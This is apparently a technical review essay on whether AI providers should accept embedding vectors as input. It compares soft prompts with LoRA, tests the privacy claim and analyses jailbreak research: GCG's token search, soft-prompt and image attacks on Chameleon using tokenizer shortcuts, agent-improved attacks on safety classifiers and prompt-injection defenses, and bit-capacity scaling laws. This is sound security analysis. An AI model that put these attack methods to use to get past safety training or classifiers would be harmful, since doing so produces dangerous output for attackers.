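The soft prompt matched LoRA's average score with about 24,000 times fewer trained parameters, but the two methods differed widely on some kinds of pictures. LoRA scored 20.2 on aerial pictures, against 9.0 for the soft prompt, but did worse than the soft prompt on sports pictures. The scores come from single runs, and repeating the training with different random seeds changed results by 20 to 28 percent.

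The best LoRA setting also lost 35 percent of the model's original score on a separate test of questions about images. A soft prompt can't cause this damage, because the customer leaves it out of unrelated requests. A server that loads LoRA matrices separately for each request could leave those out too, so soft prompts have the largest advantage over fine-tuning that permanently changes the model.

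Soft prompts needed a lot of adjustment. On one set of pictures, adding a soft prompt of eight vectors lowered the score from 27.6 to 5.9. The position of the vectors also mattered. Across nine of the sets, the average score was 8.9 without a soft prompt, 9.6 with the vectors at the front of the input, and 12.4 with the vectors between the image and the question. An interface that accepted vectors only at the front would have lost most of the benefit. On Gemma 4 12B, the average gain was only 0.8 points, and scores fell on three of the eight sets in that average.

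The researchers then asked the Qwen model, with the soft prompt in place, to describe the objects it was detecting. They condensed the descriptions into written instructions and gave these to the model without the vectors. The instructions did about as well as DetPO, the better of the two text optimizers. It may therefore be possible to express some of what the vectors contributed in text, using gradient training to find the wording.

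In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*, Chudoba, Alyaev and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts and LoRA for 20 combinations of a small model and a text task, such as arithmetic problems or tool use. Soft prompts scored higher than LoRA in at least 15 of them, though sometimes by less than a percentage point. But on Qwen3.5-2B, a soft prompt lowered accuracy on a logic test from 55 to 48 percent. On a smaller model, GEPA's text prompt beat every trained method on the same test.

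The speed measurements support Yang and colleagues more clearly. When one server handled eight tasks at once, it kept 83 to 93 percent of its normal speed with soft prompts but only 7 to 77 percent with LoRA, depending on the model and the hardware. Soft prompts lose this advantage when a company has only one task, because it can then merge the LoRA matrices into the model's weights and lose no speed.

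Chudoba and colleagues mainly proposed training the pixels of one image and sending it with every text question. This method ranked first or second of the three in 10 of the 20 combinations. Most commercial assistants already accept images, so the result weakens the case for a new interface. Their image support also weakens one objection to an embedding interface, which would not be their first continuous channel. However, training the image requires gradients, the image works only on the model it was trained for, and resizing it lowered average accuracy by 21 to 39 points.

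### What developers do now

These comparisons show what soft prompts can do when researchers train them, but they don't show that developers want them. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 working systems that use language models for multi-step tasks. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without any fine-tuning. Teams complained that fine-tuning took a lot of work and that they had to repeat it whenever the model changed. Some prompts were longer than 10,000 tokens, usually in customer-facing systems that needed many rules. These findings fit the problem that Yang and colleagues describe.

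However, 52 percent of the systems used prompts of under 500 tokens, and only 9 percent used a program to optimize their prompts, even though such programs produce readable text and need no special access. In interviews, developers said they preferred methods they could understand and revise quickly. People can't read a soft prompt, and a customer may have to retrain it for each new model, though the Carnegie Mellon and Apple vectors still improved results on a newer Qwen model by 0.8 points without retraining. The survey is a rough guide to demand, because Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks, and developers can't use an interface their provider doesn't offer.

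IBM offered a managed version in which customers supplied example inputs and outputs, and IBM's software used gradients to find what it called a prompt vector (IBM's *Prompt tuning*). Customers never handled the vectors themselves. In December 2024, IBM received a request to extend the feature to every eligible model because it was quick, needed little computing power and did not require a data scientist (IBM Ideas Portal's *Allow to use the Prompt Tuning feature from the Tuning Studio* (2024)). Six months later, IBM announced that it would withdraw the feature from its cloud service (IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service*). In December 2025, it confirmed the feature's removal from another version of the product (IBM's *watsonxai v23 is now generally available* (2025)).

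Low demand could explain the decision, but so could the effort of supporting the feature on each new model. In the same release, IBM moved all custom models to different server software. The request shows that at least one client wanted soft prompts, but such requests were apparently not enough to keep the feature going.

### Other uses, and the privacy claim

Software for running open models already includes embedding interfaces. vLLM, a widely used open-source program, lets a sender mix vectors with text in a chat message or supply the whole input as vectors. A sender who supplies the whole input as vectors also controls the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The feature is off by default, and vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* warns operators to enable it only for "trusted users" because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server. Yang and colleagues want providers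 to offer something similar to the public.

NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, which documents a product built on vLLM, lists privacy, custom embedding models and caching among the uses. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* adds vectors from a separate image encoder or a document search system. The case is strongest for custom encoders. A company with an encoder for medical scans could attach it to a language model that accepts only text, much as Lee and colleagues attached a vision encoder to GLM-5.2. It would first have to train a projector, though, because the language model can't use vectors from an unrelated system. This training usually involves backpropagating gradients through the language model.

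Caching helps when the vectors take a lot of computation to produce, as with a long video. For text it saves almost no computation, since looking up embeddings takes very little and the server still has to run every layer. Sending vectors also makes requests much larger. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 32-bit precision takes up 16 kilobytes, while a token's position in the vocabulary fits in 4 bytes. NVIDIA limits each set of vectors in its Dynamo software to 10 megabytes, enough for roughly 600 vectors of that size.

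The privacy claim is that a customer can turn sensitive text into embeddings before it reaches the server, which NVIDIA says reduces the risk of exposing it. NVIDIA's sample code takes a question about the capital of France, looks up its tokens in the embedding matrix of Llama 3.1 8B, and sends those rows unchanged. Anyone who has the matrix can reverse the lookup. For each vector *v* that arrives, they find the row *w*ₖ nearest to it:

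token = the *k* for which ‖*w*ₖ − *v*‖ is smallest

*Split-and-Denoise* (2023) uses this formula as a test attack on vectors with added noise. Without noise, the smallest distance is zero and the server recovers the exact text. The server has the matrix because it needs it to run the model, and in this case anyone else can download it too. Sending unmodified embeddings therefore hides the text from someone glancing through a log, but not from the provider or a competent eavesdropper.

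Real privacy requires a further transformation that the server can't undo. One idea is to run the model's first layers on the customer's device and send only their output. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, tested this by trying to recover the customer's text as a server that knows all the weights could. They started from random embeddings and used gradients to adjust them until the first layers produced the same output as the customer's text. They then matched each embedding to its nearest token. On questions from patients to doctors, the attack recovered 98 to almost 100 percent of the tokens for Qwen3 models of up to 30 billion parameters. The lowest recovery rate was 92 percent, on the smallest Falcon3 model.

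Compressing a text into one vector doesn't reliably hide it either. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes earlier programs that reconstructed sentences from a single embedding.

Noise offers some protection, but enough noise to hide the words can also spoil the model's answers. The attack by Fan and colleagues still worked against ordinary random noise. They defended against it better with noise calculated to disrupt the reconstruction while changing the model's output as little as possible. A customer who wants privacy would need a scheme of this kind on top of the embedding interface.

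### Leakage and forced misbehavior

Yang and colleagues' security argument is about a different kind of secrecy, the provider's. An attacker with query-only access can learn only from the replies, which carry no more information when the input is a vector than when it is text.

This is correct as a statement about capacity. An attacker who receives *q* replies of at most *L* tokens, from a vocabulary of size |*V*|, learns at most about

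*q* · *L* · log₂|*V*| bits

The type of input doesn't affect the maximum amount of information that replies can carry. For 1,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each and a vocabulary of 128,000, that maximum is 17 million bits, or about 2 megabytes. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes, so nobody could copy them in full from those replies with either kind of input.

However, two interfaces with the same limit can leak different amounts. Most replies reveal far less than the maximum, and a well-chosen input could extract more of the provider's secrets per reply. Yang and colleagues partly acknowledge this, since they offer no formal proof that the risks are equal and grant that vectors may make some behaviors quicker to find. They still describe the two interfaces as "risk-equivalent", which does not follow from a shared upper limit.

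The argument also doesn't address forced misbehavior. Someone who wants dangerous instructions needs one reply of perhaps 500 tokens, which is at most 8,500 bits and far below any limit on leakage. The risk depends on whether some permitted input makes the model write that reply, and whether the attacker can find it. Safety training works by making harmful text very unlikely in response to the inputs that people can send, and an embedding interface greatly enlarges that set of inputs. Yang and colleagues point out that the space of possible outputs stays the same, but that space already includes harmful text, because a model could in principle produce any text.

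The speed of the search is central here, though Yang and colleagues treat it as secondary. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider suspends accounts after 1,000 suspicious queries, and that finding a jailbreak takes 10,000 queries with text and 500 with vectors. Only the attacker with vectors would succeed, even though the replies carry the same amount of information in both cases. A limit on queries therefore would not make the two interfaces equally safe. The monitoring that Yang and colleagues assume is also harder when the input is a list of numbers instead of readable text.

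If vectors give customers finer and more lasting control over a model, they give the same control to people with harmful aims, so the argument that vectors are useful also weakens the argument that they are safe. The universal attack of Schwinn and colleagues is essentially ordinary soft-prompt training, with harmful requests as the examples and agreeable openings to replies as the correct answers.

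A better defense of the proposal would be that attackers without gradients may find the search too slow. But honest customers without gradients will also find it harder to find good vectors, so the provider can't cite results from gradient training as the benefit while assuming that attackers will do much worse. The attacker's search may still be harder, because a customer with labeled examples can measure small improvements, while an attacker may see only refusals until an attempt works.

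The balance of benefits and risks is different for a company that hosts an open model. Its customers can train vectors on their own copy of the weights and send them to the host, so they get the full benefit of gradients. Attackers can do the same, but they could already run the model themselves without the host's restrictions. The added risk comes mainly from people who can train vectors but can't afford to run the model at scale, and from vectors that would bypass any safeguards the host has added.

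## The case that text has the same weakness and is only harder to search

Vectors that bypass a host's safeguards would add little danger if people could get the same harmful replies by typing. Some researchers think people usually can, because safety training teaches a model to refuse without removing its ability to answer. Text and vectors enter the same network, so on this view both can produce the harmful replies, and a text attacker only has to search harder.

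Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the text attack that confirmed on Vicuna what Carlini and colleagues had conjectured. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built it by combining parts of earlier attacks, and they describe it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

### How GCG searches

GCG adds 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request and changes one of them at a time. It uses the same loss as the image attacks, and its target is an agreeable opening that restates the request. If the target left out the restatement, the added tokens could produce an agreeable first word by changing the subject, for example with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke.

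At each step, GCG computes the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to the embedding at each of the 20 positions. Suppose the token now at some position has the embedding *w*ᵤ, and a possible replacement has the embedding *w*ᵥ. The swap should change the loss by about

Δ*L* ≈ *g* · (*w*ᵥ − *w*ᵤ)

One backward pass therefore gives an estimate for every possible swap at every position. Because the estimate is poor for such large changes, GCG uses it only to shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each position, or 5,120 swaps in all. It then picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss.

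GCG runs 256,000 trial inputs over 500 steps to produce one suffix. The vector attack in *Soft Prompt Threats* needed nine steps on average and no trial inputs.

Small changes to the search made a large difference. AutoPrompt, an older program, also uses gradients to choose swaps, but it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. When the goal was to make Vicuna print an exact harmful sentence, AutoPrompt succeeded 25 percent of the time and GCG 88 percent. GBDA, one of the programs that did badly in Carlini and colleagues' tests, never succeeded. The model and the number of free tokens were the same, so the older programs had missed inputs that would have worked.

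GCG missed some too. On Llama 2, searching separately for each request succeeded 56 percent of the time. Zou and colleagues also searched for a single suffix that worked on 25 requests at once, and it then worked on 84 percent of 100 new ones. The two test sets differed, but both came from AdvBench, so working suffixes probably existed for many of the requests where the separate searches failed.

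### Text attacks on defended models

Vicuna and Llama 2 had no defenses beyond their ordinary training. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Their text attacks got past all 12, in most cases more than 90 percent of the time. Embedding attacks had already broken one of the 12, circuit breakers, and a text attack reached a 100 percent success rate against it.

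In that attack, a second language model proposed texts and learned from the score each one received, instead of using gradients to choose tokens. Another attack by Nasr and colleagues kept the best texts so far and had a language model rewrite them. They call gradient-based attacks on text "still unreliable" and recommend these methods instead. In a contest with more than 500 participants, humans eventually broke every defense in a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent. The comparison favors the humans, who had hundreds of chances to think of something new, but it still contrasts with image classifiers, where simple gradient programs had done far better than any person.

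Text gives attackers an advantage that a comparison of gradient methods leaves out, because people can write the attacks themselves. Many of the successful texts were plausible lies, such as a notice that the user's task required some other action first. A person can invent a lie like this and adapt it when it fails, but nobody can compose a persuasive list of 4,096 numbers by hand.

Gradients may not even help GCG. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama 3 8B behind a filter that blocks unnatural-looking text. After 100 steps, their version of GCG succeeded 88 percent of the time without gradients and 43 percent with them, although the three runs with gradients ranged from 4 to 82 percent. With up to 500 steps and no gradients, it reached 99 percent. These figures are probably too high, because the test counted any response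 without the wording of a refusal as a success.

The same attack did much worse against defenses that randomly change some words or characters before the model reads them, and the models still refused 62 to 88 percent of the requests. Chen, Wei and colleagues do not conclude that these defenses are safe, because the random changes also make it hard for the attack to tell which swaps helped.

AI agents have since improved the search programs. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents more than 30 published attacks and had them write better ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that labels requests as safe or unsafe. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best published attack got a "safe" label 48 percent of the time and the best new one 80 percent. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to ignore instructions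 hidden in documents, the new attacks made the model output a chosen word every time, compared with 82 percent for the best older attack after automatic tuning. The agents mostly combined and tuned known ideas, so the older programs had again left much room for improvement. All these attacks need access to the model's weights.

Larger models seem harder to search. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) tested GCG on open models of several sizes and found that its success rate fell as the models grew. It also found that GCG's measured success rate was much higher when simple checks scored only a reply's opening words than when GPT-4o judged the whole reply.

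For commercial systems, the best evidence is how much time or money a jailbreak takes. The UK government's AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested, but *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. The institute has since automated some of this work, and its *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* introduces a program that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

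In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI published estimates of the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were jailbroken, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, with no universal jailbreak found for either below an estimated cost of $14,000. The costs for the four models differed by more than a factor of a hundred. These results fit the idea that jailbreaks exist but are hard to find, though a model that resists attacks up to $14,000 might have no universal jailbreak at all. They also show that the difficulty of finding a jailbreak can matter a great deal in practice, since most attackers will not spend that much.

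### Fort's scaling law

The attacks on text suggest that misbehavior doesn't require vectors, but they don't show how much more control a vector gives. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured this on small open models. "Activations" here are the embeddings just after the lookup. Fort took random text and a random target sequence, and used gradients to change the embeddings of the first few tokens, with no limit on the size of the changes, until the model continued with exactly that target.

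The theory behind the experiment counts bits. It uses these quantities:

- *a* is the number of input positions whose vectors the attacker controls.
- *d* is the number of entries in each vector, and *p* is the number of bits that store each entry.
- *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
- *t*ₘₐₓ is the longest target that the attacker can force. In the experiments, it is the length at which half the attempts succeed.
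- χ, the "attack resistance", is the number of input bits the attacker must control to determine one output bit.
- κ, the "attack multiplier", is the number of output tokens that one controlled vector can determine.

The attacker controls *a* vectors of *d* entries with *p* bits each, or *adp* bits in total. Picking one token out of *V* takes log₂ *V* bits, so a target of *t*ₘₐₓ tokens takes *t*ₘₐₓ log₂ *V* bits. If each of those costs χ bits of input, the attacker reaches the limit when

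*adp* = χ · *t*ₘₐₓ · log₂ *V*

Dividing both sides by χ log₂ *V* gives the scaling law:

*t*ₘₐₓ = κ*a*, where κ = *dp* / (χ log₂ *V*)

Suppose a model has *d* = 512, *p* = 16, *V* = 50,000 and χ = 20. One vector holds 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits. One output token takes log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, and controlling it requires 20 × 15.6 ≈ 312 bits of input. So κ = 8,192 / 312 ≈ 26, which means one vector controls about 26 output tokens.

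A vector of 8,192 bits has 2^8192 possible values. Fort's paper gives 2^2048, which contradicts its own formula, but the mistake does not affect the results.

The measurements fit the straight line well. Doubling the number of controlled vectors roughly doubled the length of text that Fort could force. Limiting the attacker to some of the entries, or requiring the same vectors to work in several contexts, reduced that length about as much as the theory predicts. The table gives the results for all eight models.

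| Model | Entries per vector (*d*) | Output tokens per vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories 33M | 768 | 27 | 29 |
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 36 | 22 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |

Fort measured κ and calculated χ from it. Because the formula for κ does not itself predict χ, it is informative only if χ stays about the same from model to model. χ is roughly constant within the Pythia family, where wider vectors usually give more control. But width is not the only factor, since a vector controls three times as many tokens in Pythia 1.4B as in Phi-1, even though the two models have vectors of the same width.

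The attack also worked when the changed vector was far from the target. Control of Pythia 70M did not weaken with up to 100 ordinary tokens between the two, and with 2,000 tokens between them, one vector still determined about 8 output tokens. A customer's vectors at the start of a long prompt could therefore affect the reply.

### Tokens and vectors compared bit for bit

Fort then attacked Pythia 70M through text. At each position in turn, the program tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the best one. It needed about 12 tokens to force one random output token, 17 to force two and 33 to force four. Fort's weighted average is about 8 attack tokens for each output token. With vectors, each position could force 24 output tokens, so vectors gave about 200 times as much control per position.

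However, a vector in this model also contains far more bits than a token: 8,192 compared with 15.6, or about 525 times as many. If control depended only on bits, vectors should have been 525 times as strong as tokens, but they were 200 times as strong, a difference of a factor of 2.6. Measured by χ, text attacks used about 8 input bits per output bit and vector attacks about 22. Fort writes in the introduction that the two attacks are within a factor of two of each other per bit, though the results give 2.6, and concludes that vectors are stronger mainly because they contain more bits.

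So text was the more efficient channel per bit. Fort suggests this is because the model was trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors.

The two numbers may be close partly by luck. The vector figure assumes that all 16 bits of every entry matter, which Fort doubts. If the same model stored its entries in 32 bits, χ for vectors would double to 43, but the extra precision would probably be almost no help to an attacker.

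The text figure depends on the search program, which never revised earlier tokens. *Claudini* used a similar test with a better search, in which programs chose 15 tokens to make the model produce 10 random ones. Solutions are known to exist, because a prompt can contain the target and an instruction to repeat it. Even so, one of the strongest published programs had an average loss of 4.02 on new targets, where zero means the model is certain to produce the target. The best program written by Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. Only one agent, GPT-5.5, found that it could put the target itself in the input.

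Getting a model that follows instructions to produce a given output may therefore take little more than one input token per output token, plus a few for the instruction. Arbitrary sequences cannot take fewer than one per output token, because there would be too few possible inputs. A better text search would thus make text look even more efficient per bit and narrow the gap per position, but that gap would still be large.

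The next table compares the number of bits in several inputs.

| Input | Bits |
|---|---|
| Suffix of 20 tokens, vocabulary of 50,000 | 312 |
| One vector of 512 entries, 16 bits each | 8,192 |
| One vector of 4,096 entries, 16 bits each | 65,536 |
| Color image of 224 by 224 pixels, 8 bits per value | 1,204,224 |

The image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values and nearly 3,900 times as many bits as the suffix. Not all of those bits are useful to an attacker, since a vision encoder turns many slightly different images into almost the same vectors. An attacker could also use a longer suffix. About 77,000 tokens would contain as many bits as the image, and many assistants accept prompts longer than that. The main advantage of images and vectors is that they fit these bits into a few positions and that the model's output changes smoothly when they change slightly.

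### How much text one vector can hold

Fort used small models and one or a few vectors at a time. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, looked for the limit on how much text a single vector can hold, using larger models. For each text, they trained one vector to make an unchanged model reproduce the text in full. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single vector could hold up to 1,568 tokens from books or fan fiction, or 792 tokens of random words.

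The theoretical maximum is Fort's formula with χ set to 1. The model's vectors have 4,096 entries and its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the limit is

4,096 × 16 / log₂ 128,256 ≈ 3,860 tokens

Whether the model could reproduce a text depended less on the text's length than on how hard it was for the model to predict. Kuratov and colleagues measured this difficulty, or surprise, in bits by adding up the negative log probability of each token given the ones before it. The vector could remove about 4,900 bits of surprise for books and 4,500 for random words, and the model reproduced any text with less surprise than that. The vector could hold longer passages from books than sequences of random words because the model can already predict much of a book's wording.

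Dividing the vector's 65,536 bits by 4,900 or 4,500 gives about 13 or 15 input bits per output bit, close to the 15 to 25 that Fort found in the much smaller Pythia models.

The figure of 1,568 tokens needs correcting because Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99 percent of its tokens correctly when given the true text before each one. When the model has to continue from its own output, one early mistake can ruin everything after it. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that vectors trained for 1,568 tokens scored 99.96 percent with the true text but averaged only 40 percent without it. They then lengthened the target one token at a time, moving on only when the model reproduced everything so far without error. With this method the model reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens exactly, so the large capacity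 holds up under the stricter test.

Two trained vectors can also determine a text all at once. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) placed one vector at the start of the input and repeated the other in every later position. Llama 3.1 8B then predicted up to 724 tokens of ordinary text in a single pass, with at least 99 percent accuracy and without seeing any of its own output. The input had to be as long as the text.

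### Exact strings and harmful replies

An attacker who forces a model to print 1,438 chosen tokens has to know them all beforehand, because they are the target of the optimization. If the tokens are instructions for a weapon, the attacker learns nothing from them. An attack is dangerous when the model supplies knowledge or does work that the attacker could not, and the model can do that only if the attack leaves its abilities intact.

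Vectors trained to reproduce a text tend to damage those abilities. When Tarasov and colleagues put such a vector in front of ordinary test questions, scores on multiple-choice tests fell moderately, even when the original text was still in the input. When the model had to write its answers, its performance collapsed almost completely. Blocking the vector's influence in the early layers restored the model's abilities. Vectors trained for other purposes don't necessarily cause this damage, as the useful soft prompts show, but the ability to force text is a poor measure of the ability to cause harm.

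Exact strings do matter when another program acts on the output. The attack on GPT-OSS-Safeguard only had to force a short verdict of "safe", and one wrong command from an agent that can delete files might be enough to cause harm. Such strings are short, so text is often enough to force them. Using 20 attack tokens, GCG made Vicuna print 88 percent of a set of exact harmful sentences averaging 16 tokens. At Fort's rate of 8 attack tokens for each output token, 20 should have controlled only two or three. Part of the difference comes from a larger model and a better search, and part from the targets, since models assign much higher probability to ordinary sentences than to random tokens.

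Producing a harmful reply may take even less control than producing a short exact string. Suppose safety training has reduced the probability of an agreeable opening to one in a billion, or about 30 bits of surprise. At 8 input bits per output bit, overcoming that would take 240 bits, and a 20-token suffix carries 312. A single vector can carry far more than needed. This calculation shows only that text can carry enough information for a jailbreak, not that a suitable suffix exists for a given model, so the successful attacks on text are more important evidence.

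Those attacks show that text has the same flaw, so a provider that accepts only text has not removed it. But Fort, whose bit counts support this view, also calls tokenization, in some sense, "a very powerful defense" because it gives the attacker so little control at each position. Someone with the weights can run GCG's 256,000 trials in private, but a customer of a commercial service would have to send every one to the provider.

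## Whether turning images into tokens restores safety

If tokenization makes text hard to search, a developer might protect a model that accepts images by turning the images into tokens too. Meta's Chameleon models tokenize images with vector quantization, which rounds each image vector to a codebook entry. But an attacker still chooses the pixels and can change them in tiny steps. The rounding may stop the attack or only make it harder to compute.

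### Why rounding blocks the gradient

An image attack needs to know how the loss *L* changes when a pixel *x* changes. The chain rule gives this as a product:

∂*L*/∂*x* = ∂*L*/∂*e* · ∂*e*/∂*h* · ∂*h*/∂*x*

Here *h* is the vector from the encoder and *e* is the codebook entry that replaces it. The middle factor is zero almost everywhere, because a slight change in *h* leaves the nearest entry the same. On the boundary between two entries, *e* jumps and the factor is undefined. Gradient descent therefore has no direction to follow, even when a slightly larger change to the image would make the model misbehave.

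Suppose a codebook has only two entries, 0 and 1, and *h* is 0.3. The quantizer outputs 0, and it still outputs 0 if *h* rises to 0.31, so the computed gradient is zero. But an attacker who wants a 1 can pretend that the output rises along with *h* and keep pushing *h* upward. Once *h* passes 0.5, the output changes to 1. This trick, called the straight-through estimator, uses the real quantizer to compute the model's output but computes the gradient as if the quantizer had returned its input unchanged.

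### The precedent from image classifiers

Approximate gradients of this kind defeated several defenses for image classifiers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from one leading conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Thermometer encoding, the defense most like an image tokenizer, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50 percent accuracy when an attacker could change every color value by about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and 80 percent when they also trained the classifier on attacks. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by keeping the real encoding in the forward calculation but replacing each sudden step with a smooth ramp when computing gradients.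 Accuracy fell to 0 percent without adversarial training and 30 percent with it. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50 percent, so the encoding had made the trained classifier worse, because it had learned to resist a weaker attack than the one it now faced.

The original results already showed that attacks with full access to the trained model were missing inputs that worked. Those attacks cut its accuracy only to 80 percent, while attacks built on a different classifier cut it to 67 percent. Someone with full access can also use the attacks built on the other classifier, so full access should have lowered accuracy at least as far.

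They also defeated a defense that reduces the number of color levels, by ignoring the rounding when they computed gradients. This kind of approximation has to be limited to the gradient calculation. When they also used one in the forward calculation against thermometer encoding, the attack was many times less effective.

### A shortcut around Chameleon's tokenizer

In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to Chameleon-7B, a chat model that refuses harmful requests. The model turns an image into 1,024 vectors of 256 numbers each, then rounds each vector to a token. The researchers trained a small network, which they call a tokenizer shortcut, to imitate this step smoothly.

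The shortcut has two variants. The embedding shortcut takes a vector from before the rounding and directly outputs an embedding close to that of the correct token. The one-hot shortcut gives every possible token a score, *z*ₖ, and turns the scores into probabilities. The model then receives the average of all the token embeddings *w*ₖ, weighted by those probabilities:

*e* = Σₖ *p*ₖ*w*ₖ, where *p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/τ)

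The temperature τ controls how widely the probability spreads across tokens. At τ = 1, nearly all the probability went to one token and the gradient for the others vanished, so Rando and colleagues used τ = 6.

They made a separate image for each of 80 harmful requests, starting from an ordinary picture and taking up to 500 gradient steps, with no limit on how far the image could change. The target was an agreeable opening that restated the request. When the target was only "Sure", both shortcuts succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. The table gives the main results in percent. GCG is a text attack, so it needs no image.

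| Attack on Chameleon-7B | With the shortcut | With the real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Image, one-hot shortcut | 71.3 | 47.5 |
| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | – | 63.8 |
| No attack | – | 2.5 |

The paper's claim that images beat text rests on success rates of 71.3 and 63.8 percent, a difference of six requests out of 80. It also depends on leaving the shortcut in place, so that Chameleon never receives an image token and is in effect a model with a continuous image input. Someone who has the weights can run it that way, but they could then send free vectors and wouldn't need an image. A finished image uploaded to an ordinary copy of Chameleon goes through the real tokenizer, and there the better image attack worked on 38 requests, compared with 51 for GCG.

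The same condition applies to the saving in computation. Successful attacks of both kinds took about 100 steps. An image step runs 1,024 tokens forward and backward through the model once, while a GCG step tries 512 suffixes of 20 tokens. Counting a backward pass as three forward passes, Rando and colleagues estimate 400,000 units of work for an image and 1,060,000 for a suffix. They describe the image attack as needing three times less computation, though the ratio is closer to two and a half. The real saving may be larger, because the estimate leaves out the target reply, which GCG has to process again for every suffix it tries. But many of these images stop working once the tokenizer is back.

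The embedding shortcut probably failed because it let the optimization settle on vectors between tokens, which rounding then moves. The same shortcut produced the paper's best universal image, which worked on 72.5 percent of requests not used to make it. Rando and colleagues give no figure for that image with the real tokenizer, but the results for single requests suggest that it would do badly. The one-hot shortcut can only produce mixtures of real token embeddings, so its images lose less effectiveness when the vectors are rounded.

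I would not read 47.5 percent as the most that an image attack on Chameleon can achieve.

The attack seems to have used the shortcut in both the forward and backward passes, which Athalye and colleagues found works poorly. It was also very sensitive to the temperature. With the real tokenizer, its success rate was 36 percent at τ = 4, 47.5 percent at τ = 6 and 7.8 percent at τ = 8. When one setting changes the results this much, a better search can usually improve them.

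### A defense trained on text

Rando and colleagues also attacked a copy of Chameleon protected by circuit breakers, the defense that acts on a model's internal states. Although the defense was trained only on text, it cut the attack success rate from 71.3 percent to zero for the one-hot images and from 70.0 to 3.8 percent for the embedding images. GCG's success rate fell from 63.8 to 10.0 percent. The image tests kept the shortcut in place, so the defense worked even when the model received vectors that match no token. One possible explanation is that text and images lead to similar internal states once a harmful reply begins.

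With this protection, the model often produced gibberish, so Rando and colleagues had to exclude replies with more than 15 special characters when counting successful attacks. The model refused only about two thirds of the requests that came with an attack image, although almost none of its other replies were harmful. Stronger attacks have also broken circuit breakers on other models, through both embeddings and text. The Chameleon result is therefore better evidence that a defense can carry over from text to images than that this defense is strong.

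Filters that look for unnatural text would not work the same way on images, because the attack images were slightly less surprising to the model than ordinary pictures. GCG's suffixes, by contrast, made the prompt more surprising than a normal one.

### How small changes to an image move its tokens

A third party who hides an attack in a normal-looking picture can't change the pixels as freely as Rando and colleagues did. Bhagwatkar and colleagues studied this case. Their cheapest attack ignores the tokens and the language model, and simply pushes the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their original values:

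maximize Σᵢ ‖*h*ᵢ(*x* + δ) − *h*ᵢ(*x*)‖², with no entry of δ larger than ε

The attack works on the vectors before quantization, so the attacker needs the encoder but not the codebook. On TiTok, a tokenizer that represents an image with 128 tokens, changing each color value by at most 4 levels typically replaced about 125 or more of the tokens. Quantization did not prevent this, because the encoder can turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in the vectors. However, the system often still recognized the image correctly after its tokens were replaced.

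UniTok, another tokenizer, can also classify images by matching them to written labels. An attack on the whole classifier, using the straight-through estimator, cut its average accuracy on three datasets from 84.1 to 0.0 percent when the attacker could change each color value by 2 levels. The attack on the encoder alone, which needs less compute, left accuracies of 0.0, 6.2 and 7.1 percent. In a chat model built from UniTok and Llama 2, an attack on the whole system cut accuracy on questions about pictures from 66.9 to 10.0 percent.

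Bhagwatkar and colleagues then retrained the encoder so that an attacked image would produce nearly the same vectors as the original image had produced before retraining. They left the codebook and the language model unchanged. The table gives UniTok's average classification accuracy, in percent, under the stronger attack.

| Largest change in training | No attack | 2 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
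| Original tokenizer | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 levels | 82.4 | 60.3 | 36.0 |
| 8 levels | 77.8 | 65.1 | 50.1 |
| 12 levels | 72.8 | 61.8 | 51.5 |
| 16 levels | 66.7 | 58.7 | 49.3 |

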